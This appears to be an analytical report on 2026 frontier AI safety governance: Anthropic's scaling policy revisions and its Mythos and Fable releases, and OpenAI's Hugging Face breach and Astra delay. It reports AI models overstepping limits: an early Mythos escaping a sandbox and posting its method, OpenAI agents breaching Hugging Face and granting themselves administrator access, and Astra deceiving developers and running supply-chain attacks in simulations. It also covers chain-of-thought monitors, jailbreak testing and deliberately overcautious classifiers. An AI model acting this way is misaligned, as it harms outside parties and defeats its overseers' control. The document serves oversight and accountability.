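The old policy did constrain Anthropic in one sense, because while a version was in force, employees could point to a written rule and ask whether the company had followed it. Breaking the rule would have been embarrassing, and Anthropic had to publish any change to it. These pressures probably helped produce the ASL-3 safeguards.

But the company could always change the rule. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust has no veto, and Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic could amend earlier versions in a similar way, and often did. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams rush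 their tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. Some revisions made the policy stricter, for example by adding thresholds, and Anthropic gave plausible reasons for most of its changes.

Unlike these details, a promise to pause matters almost entirely when the company would rather not keep it. If the company can withdraw the promise as the conditions for a pause come close to being met, the promise is mainly a forecast of what the company expects to do. Anthropic withdrew its promise after concluding that it might soon be unable to comply with its policy without stopping. No model had clearly reached a point where the policy required a pause, so Anthropic did not break the promise. But for people who had counted on a pause at that stage, the result was much the same as if it had.

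The policy committed Anthropic to follow a procedure and explain any departures from it, but not to pause, so employees who called the policy binding were right only about the procedure. A company that wanted to bind itself more firmly could give an independent body a veto over weakening safeguards, or announce such changes a year before they took effect. It could still break its promise under either arrangement, but not as soon as the promise became inconvenient.

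### Moving the threshold for AI research

The policy's threshold for automated research and development (R&D) covers AI that dramatically speeds up the work of researchers. Anthropic worries that faster progress could make every other danger arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. It also uses this threshold to decide whether a model is "highly capable" and therefore subject to the rules on outside review and delay.

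| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation, and the trend could accelerate further |
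| 3.4, July 2026 | The same test of replacement; or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice both that rate and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI helped much, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely |

Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. If the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine) at double the rate.

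The July change could determine whether the threshold is met. Suppose growth would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, which could meet the April definition, but no faster than before, so it would not meet the July one. Anthropic gave this kind of case as its reason for the change, explaining that it wanted to detect the start of a cycle in which AI improves itself ever faster. That aim is coherent, but Anthropic raised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date on which its next Risk Report would assess its models.

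### METR's reviews

The non-profit METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's first two Risk Reports. In February Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR published an original and an updated review in May and expected Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly (METR, 2026). Outside review therefore seems to have had some effect before the policy required it.

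The terms of outside reviews were not always as generous as those the policy sets for required ones. In October, METR reviewed another section of the August report, on AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The Trust could also have ordered an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

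In its public report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

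The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. But no one can measure the speed of AI research to within 2%, so "about two" would have informed readers better. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking they had not.

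This is a problem for Karnofsky's argument. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer had to halt automatically if it crossed the threshold, so staff should have found it easier to admit how close they were. Yet the public report still made Anthropic look further from the threshold than the private one did, so fear of a forced pause can't have been the only reason for playing down such results.

METR published a broader study on the same day, based on unusually extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to three times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),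 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a fair concern, and a company that cared only about safety would share it. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word for the most important part of the case.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal post, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She had not worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence, so her view is an expert's reading of the public documents.

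### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file an S-1, a document that tells investors about a company's business and risks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

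The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's expected rate of progress. The policy sensibly allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, because by the time benchmark results confirmed a faster trend, the company would already have done the research that produced them.

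Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had written a voluntary policy partly to warn the public about such moments, but it disclosed the news in a legally required document. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

The declaration still gives Karnofsky's side some support. Anthropic announced a threshold crossing based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. It might well have avoided doing so if the announcement had obliged it to stop. But the announcement was easier to make because it required Anthropic to do much less.

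At this threshold, version 3.4 calls on Anthropic to:

- pursue ambitious research projects on information security;
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems;
- assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings;
- become better than its outside bug hunters at finding ways around its safeguards;
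- report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with an outside review.

Anthropic judged that it had already met its goal for finding ways around its weapons classifiers. The policy sets no deadline for the other goals and does not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models until it meets them. The recommendations that Anthropic can't promise to follow alone include stronger safeguards that would prevent even its own employees and the most capable governments from misusing a model.

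Anthropic would have to delay only in the situations described in the appendix. OpenAI and Google were releasing their own frontier models that autumn, so Anthropic would have struggled to find clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. It would also have needed strong evidence that all of its close competitors had their risks under control. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

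The effect on outside review is less clear. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, but Anthropic's November conclusion was about the company's progress, not about any released model. Anthropic could argue that the rules for highly capable models did not yet apply, although that would be a poor reading of a threshold that includes expected progress. Anthropic published its last Risk Report on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. If that report covers a highly capable model and leaves out as much as METR had to, the policy will require Anthropic to show a nearly complete version to an outside reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days.

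## Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, then releases a guarded version

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Six weeks later it withheld its strongest model, Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require this. It had also held back a model four years earlier, for a different reason.

### The chatbot of 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It used the model for safety research and did not release it publicly. In March 2023 the company said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

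The delay probably set Anthropic back a great deal, since Claude reached the public three and a half months after ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME in 2024 that he suspected waiting had been right but that it wasn't clear-cut. His doubt is reasonable, because OpenAI's launch started the race Anthropic had hoped not to start, so Anthropic's restraint postponed it by a few months at best.

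### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic was mainly worried about how people would use its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model is general-purpose, but it programs so well that it can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts.

| 2026 | What happened | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic put an early Mythos Preview into internal use | Its own staff |
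| Late March | Leaked material hinted at the model | Staff and some early partners |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing | 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, once they met its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Fable: everyone. Mythos: Glasswing partners |
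| 12 June | The US government restricted both models | Nobody |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Fable: everyone. Mythos: a set of US organisations |
| 9 November | Anthropic launched version 5.2 of both | Fable: everyone. Mythos: approved applicants |

Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this was the company's first such review before internal deployment. In a later test, an early version still caused a problem. It broke out of a restricted computer as instructed, but then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic described the final Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves.

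The public first heard of the model through a leak. VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026) dates the leaked materials to about two weeks before the announcement. By then Anthropic had already given some partners access, so the leak does not explain why Anthropic restricted the model. The leak may have affected when Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic said in its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

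### The scores behind the decision

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 0.67, a difference of about 240 tasks solved on the first attempt. On Cybench, an older set of hacking contests, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in every trial, so the test could no longer measure its limits.

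Anthropic gave less weight to Mythos Preview's 16-point gain on one benchmark, which would not normally keep a product off the market, than to its work with real software, where it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. An outside tester also reported that the model completed a simulated exercise that no other frontier model had finished and that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed another exercise, based on industrial control systems.

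### A restriction outside the policy

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed four dangers under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models acting against their developers' wishes, and automated research. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe low, and thought the risk from new weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Cyberattacks were not among the four dangers, though OpenAI's framework does have thresholds for them.

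Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily, since its own policy would have allowed it to sell the model to anyone. Even the new version of the policy did not cover the danger that mattered most in this decision, so it would have given outsiders almost no help in predicting what Anthropic would do with a very capable hacking model.

Anthropic had not imposed the restriction under a published rule, so there were no published conditions for lifting it. The company wrote in April that it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model. The plan was sensible, but Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work or who besides the company would judge them.

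The policy did require Anthropic to discuss how Mythos Preview changed its latest Risk Report, and the company did so in the system card. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion came too late. Anthropic treated 7 April as the date of deployment, but wrote that day that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Anthropic has the better excuse, because giving partners access under contract is much less like a public launch than giving it to hundreds of millions of free users. Still, the partners could already have misused the model or lost control of it, and such a discussion is supposed to cover those risks.

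### Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted users

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 9 June, it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". It launched one new model as both Claude Fable 5, which was available to everyone and had the safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some of them lifted for Glasswing partners.

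Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasised how quickly Anthropic went from considering the model too disruptive for existing safeguards to releasing a public version. The contrast is real but slightly misleading, because Fable 5 did not offer the public everything that Anthropic had withheld in April. Its classifiers screened for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that CyberScoop noted was already public, answered those requests instead.

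Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious. They blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, but intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. Anthropic also began storing all traffic on these models for 30 days so that it could study attacks, a change it admitted hurt it with business customers. It was willing to annoy biologists and security researchers to launch sooner, writing that its priority was "to safely release Fable as soon as we could".

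The evidence for the safeguards was good but incomplete. In Anthropic's main cyber evaluation, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, but the test didn't include attempts to get around them. Outside bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole range of blocked abilities. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic could have waited to see how far the institute got with more time. Anthropic argued that no model can be completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that it only needed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before attackers used them widely.

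Fable 5 also gave worse help with some requests about building highly capable AI, and at first it did not tell users. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, and Anthropic quickly changed the model so that users would know when it limited a request. The hidden limit may have served safety, but it also hindered Anthropic's competitors. Users who can see a limit can at least complain about it or go elsewhere.

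### Three days on the market

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that month, after a funding round valued it at $965 billion.

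The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases by all the leading ones.

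Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that a new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it flagged more harmless programming requests. These results suggest that Amazon had not reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. They come from Anthropic, which wanted to make its product available again, but the company says that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre agreed the safeguards were extremely strong.

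The government let a small group of organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June but kept Fable 5 blocked. Fortune (2026) found it unclear what officials had required of Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

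The episode was awkward for Anthropic, which had long said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Anthropic replied that they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and that this order met neither condition.

### What changed between April and June

Mythos 5 was at least as dangerous as Mythos Preview. Anthropic told Glasswing partners to expect it to be comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases. But the safeguards had improved, and the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch. The improved safeguards are the best justification for the June decision, and they fit the condition Anthropic had set in April.

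Patched software is a much weaker justification. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75, or about 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some fixes would have gone unannounced, and the usual 90 days for repairs had not yet passed, but defenders had clearly not finished when Fable 5 came out. The remaining flaws mattered less if the safeguards kept Fable 5 from helping attackers find them, but attackers would still have plenty to exploit if the safeguards failed.

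Anthropic also expected many companies to develop similar models soon, so the benefit of waiting was shrinking. The tests after the Amazon report do not prove that this forecast had come true, because they involved only simple flaws.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to launch, since it expected demand to be "very high". It cut the price to $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), from the $25 it had set for Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't tell how much commercial reasons mattered, but if Anthropic had had no others, it probably would not have blocked most biology questions or kept its business customers' data.

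Anthropic has kept the two-part arrangement. In October it opened a larger verification programme with three levels of access for security professionals, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. On 9 November it again offered one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, while anyone can use Fable. Blocked cyber questions still go to Opus 4.8, and biology questions now go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The gap between what the public and vetted users can do may therefore be growing, which would make the classifiers more important with each version.

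### Publicity, privilege and a short lead

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) describes panic among executives and officials after the announcement, and a company that sells security tools can profit from such panic. Some of Anthropic's early numbers were also too high. Mythos Preview's estimate was that it had found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from independent firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that about 91% were real but only 62% were serious. At that rate, the total would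 be nearly 3,900.

That is still a very large number, and outside testers contradict Schneier's claim about the model's abilities. The UK institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, and Mozilla's results support the same conclusion. There is also good reason to withhold details of an unfixed flaw. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare.

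The 2022 delay is better evidence of restraint than the 2026 delay, if both are judged as costly signals. Anthropic gave up a possible lead over everyone in 2022 and got little publicity in return. In 2026 it gave up nine weeks of general sales, but it became famous for having a model too dangerous to sell and gave some of the world's largest companies access to that model. Anthropic may have been just as sincere the second time, but outsiders have less reason to be sure.

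Another objection concerns those large companies. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, Google and Amazon have invested in it, and all three received a powerful security tool that a small software firm or a hospital could not get. Anthropic chose them because billions of people depend on their products. This is a convincing reason to start with them, since one repair at Apple protects far more people than one at a small firm. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and later let others apply.

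Large firms kept another advantage, though, because they have staff to fix what the model finds. Business customers using the weaker Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and several told Anthropic that they were badly short of time. Anthropic still decides who gets access. In April, it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the security work. This would help with the conflict of interest if that body also chose the members.

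The last objection is that withholding a model achieves little if rivals will have something similar within months, as happened with GPT-2. Anthropic agreed that its lead would be short, and said this was why it started Glasswing at once. Even a few months can be valuable when maintainers need two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. But some maintainers could not keep up and asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A longer delay would have helped them more than a better model, but Anthropic could not promise that its rivals would wait.

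## OpenAI delays Astra and releases it four weeks later

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI also had models that were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In July, while the company was testing this ability, several of its models left their restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Within weeks, OpenAI suspected that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework. It delayed Astra, added safeguards and began releasing it on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its suspicion.

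### The warning signs of May and June

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the breach. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The account of the June alert comes from the company's longer technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
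|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed agents (models working on their own) exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents' messages | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
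| 4–8 July | Heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service | The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led investigators to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, traced the breach to its own models and said so publicly |

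The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI did not know for about a week that its models were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Each decision is fairly easy to understand on its own. An engineer who gets an alert about suspicious activity during a hacking test may think the test is meant to produce it. The security team in July had an outage to repair and a known weakness to close. But the leaders handling the July response did not know what another team had seen in May, so they could not consider it when testing resumed. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had a similar problem in 2022, when the company they oversaw did not tell them about ChatGPT.

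OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the incident. It had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the monitors it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

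The company also changed its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a sufficient reason under the new rule.

OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. They received about 1,300 transcripts and published 91 pages on how the agents had worked together. METR praised this access as an excellent precedent. But the period they studied began after the May sightings, the June alert and the July outage, so the public knows about the failure to escalate mostly from OpenAI. Its account is more credible because it includes details that embarrass the company.

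Government investigators may learn more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. European rules may help less. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the rules' reporting duties may not cover the model that did most of the work, which OpenAI used only for internal research.

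### What staff said about the pressure

Current and former employees told Wired about pressure to ship products, in the August 2026 article "The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI". Such pressure could make staff slower to interrupt a test, especially if a launch depends on its results. But OpenAI was not planning to release the research model that led the attack, so the pressure is at most part of the explanation. Poor communication between teams could have led to the same decisions without any pressure to ship.

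In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, said researchers were very worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". Shipper does not work at OpenAI, so his account is second-hand, but it is supported by OpenAI's public confirmation two weeks later that the signs went back to May.

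David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned that autumn. He argued in The Atlantic that iterative deployment "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes this from TechCrunch's coverage and reports OpenAI's response that it continues to improve its safety measures.

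Robinson's argument deserves attention because he knew the launch process well. It also applies to the Hugging Face breach, although that happened during testing. OpenAI found and repaired the gaps in its monitoring only after its models had used them against another company.

### From suspicion to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model meets the threshold in either of two ways:

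- It finds previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develops working attacks on them, without human help.
- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The announcement raised questions about the July breach, in which models had attacked real systems without anyone directing them to. Fortune (2026) had already reported that experts suspected OpenAI had passed its own red line. The lawyer Nathan Calvin stressed that the framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it continues developing a Critical model.

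OpenAI had given a rating one level lower, High, to GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model since July and one of the two models involved in the breach. OpenAI can reasonably defend this rating, because breaking into one company does not show that a model can defeat many well-protected critical systems. But the definition leaves a lot of room for judgement. Whether development has to stop could depend on how either "many" or "hardened", OpenAI's word for well-protected, is interpreted.

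OpenAI repeatedly said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. Axios, citing the technical report, wrote that on 19 July, in a separate test, another internal model from the same family as Astra created administrator access for itself inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI therefore had reason to worry about the Astra family's behavior as well as its capabilities.

| 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | What it still allowed or held back |
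|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out the Critical level | It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, and let other work continue |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | Smaller-scale training and tests continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra | It held back some smaller experimental runs |
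| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | It planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers |
| 3 September | Began the release with a limited set of organisations | Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow over the coming days |

The pause OpenAI disclosed on 18 August covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the company's first pause in development for safety reasons. OpenAI was already describing the pause in the past tense when it disclosed it. Outsiders could more easily follow the hold on the largest run, which began before the announcement and lasted ten days after it.

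In August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to secure its systems. The statements are compatible, since the incident and the evidence about Astra could both have contributed to the slowdown. But the pause can't be credited entirely to the framework, because it also followed a serious security failure.

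OpenAI continued training and testing Astra where its new security rules allowed. This probably complied with the framework's wording, because the framework requires a halt when a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI gave Astra that rating only once it thought adequate safeguards were ready. The company did act on its suspicion before it was sure, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. But a rule that development must halt at a Critical rating will rarely have any effect if a lab can delay the formal rating until its safeguards are finished.

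### What the safeguards had to achieve

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September, it said the safeguards had to cover the danger that people might use Astra to attack well-protected systems and the danger that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had asked for. The company wanted to "robustly prevent" the misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" the unauthorised actions, but it did not set a maximum failure rate for either.

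OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had used almost the same wording in July for a model rated one level lower. In practice, OpenAI required more safeguards for Astra, with stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files, tests that could block internal use, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. But both documents say "sufficiently minimize", so readers can't tell from the wording how much stricter the requirements became.

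OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. It also reported that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach off-limits targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

### Refusing 91.5% of hard requests

Astra's refusal rate on OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests does not show how often ordinary users can get dangerous help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the tests use deliberately difficult prompts, written by attacker models that OpenAI had told to defeat earlier GPT models. Older models were bound to do badly on them, so the gap between 59% and 91.5% probably exaggerates the improvement. To check that Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used in training.

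The score is also for the model alone. The public product has separate classifiers that can block a dangerous request the model fails to refuse, so the whole system should do better than 91.5%. The improvement will be smaller if prompts that get past the model also tend to get past the classifiers.

Attackers can also try again. As an illustration, if each attempt had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra and the attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Sol would almost certainly fail within ten independent attempts. Astra would therefore be much better than Sol, but still not reliable by itself. OpenAI also ran a more realistic test in which attackers adapted to the model's answers over several turns, and reported that Astra improved on earlier models there too.

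These tests support the claim that Astra is harder to trick than Sol with the methods OpenAI tried. They can't show how long a skilled group would need to find a new method, or how much damage one success would do. For a model that can attack well-protected systems, that damage matters at least as much as the failure rate. OpenAI's decision to keep Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for vetted users addresses that damage better than a higher refusal score would.

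### No attempts on off-limits targets

For the other test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been working on in July and placed a tempting target nearby. A model could try to solve its task, give up, or attack the surrounding security systems. OpenAI ran the test in a simulated environment and did not let its cyber safeguards intervene, to see what the models would choose to do. Astra never tried to attack the target and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

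Sol's score was 56% in the 1 September announcement, but two days later OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave 48% for what appears to be the same evaluation. Such percentages depend on the details of the test, and the two figures may come from different versions of it. Astra scored zero both times, so the difference hardly affects the comparison.

Zero failures is also stronger evidence of safety after more trials. A model that passes 100 independent trials could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 3%, or about 0.3% if it passes 1,000. METR and Redwood found that around 1,200 agents had exchanged messages in the July incident. Among that many agents, even a 0.3% failure rate would produce three or four failures on average, and one failure can become much more serious when agents share what they find.

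OpenAI acknowledged some of these limits on 9 September, six days after the release began. It added to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and clarified how the test related to Astra's training. The correction was honest, but it would have been more useful on 1 September, when OpenAI cited the result as one reason to release the model.

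OpenAI also ran a perhaps more realistic test, with less dramatic results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra still received flags for serious misbehaviour, but about half as many as Sol.

### What outsiders tested

OpenAI designed and ran these tests and judged the results itself. On 7 August it had promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations, and the system card includes sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. However, the framework does not require any outside group to approve a release.

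AISI's findings are the most important evidence against OpenAI's claim that Astra was better behaved. Before the public release, AISI gave models a hacking exercise in a simulated world and watched for attacks nobody had asked for. Astra invented fake identities to deceive software developers, among other things. It did such things more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Astra ran supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust, in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

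AISI got the 29% figure with the classifiers designed to block such attacks switched off and with language models simulating everything, so it doesn't show how often Astra misbehaves in real tasks. But OpenAI's test also kept its cyber safeguards from intervening, and it ranked the two models in the opposite order. Astra may have learned to behave well in situations resembling the July incident without learning to do so more generally. AISI's scenarios may also have prompted misbehavior in ways that OpenAI's did not. Either way, the claim that Astra is "better aligned than Sol" depends heavily on the test used.

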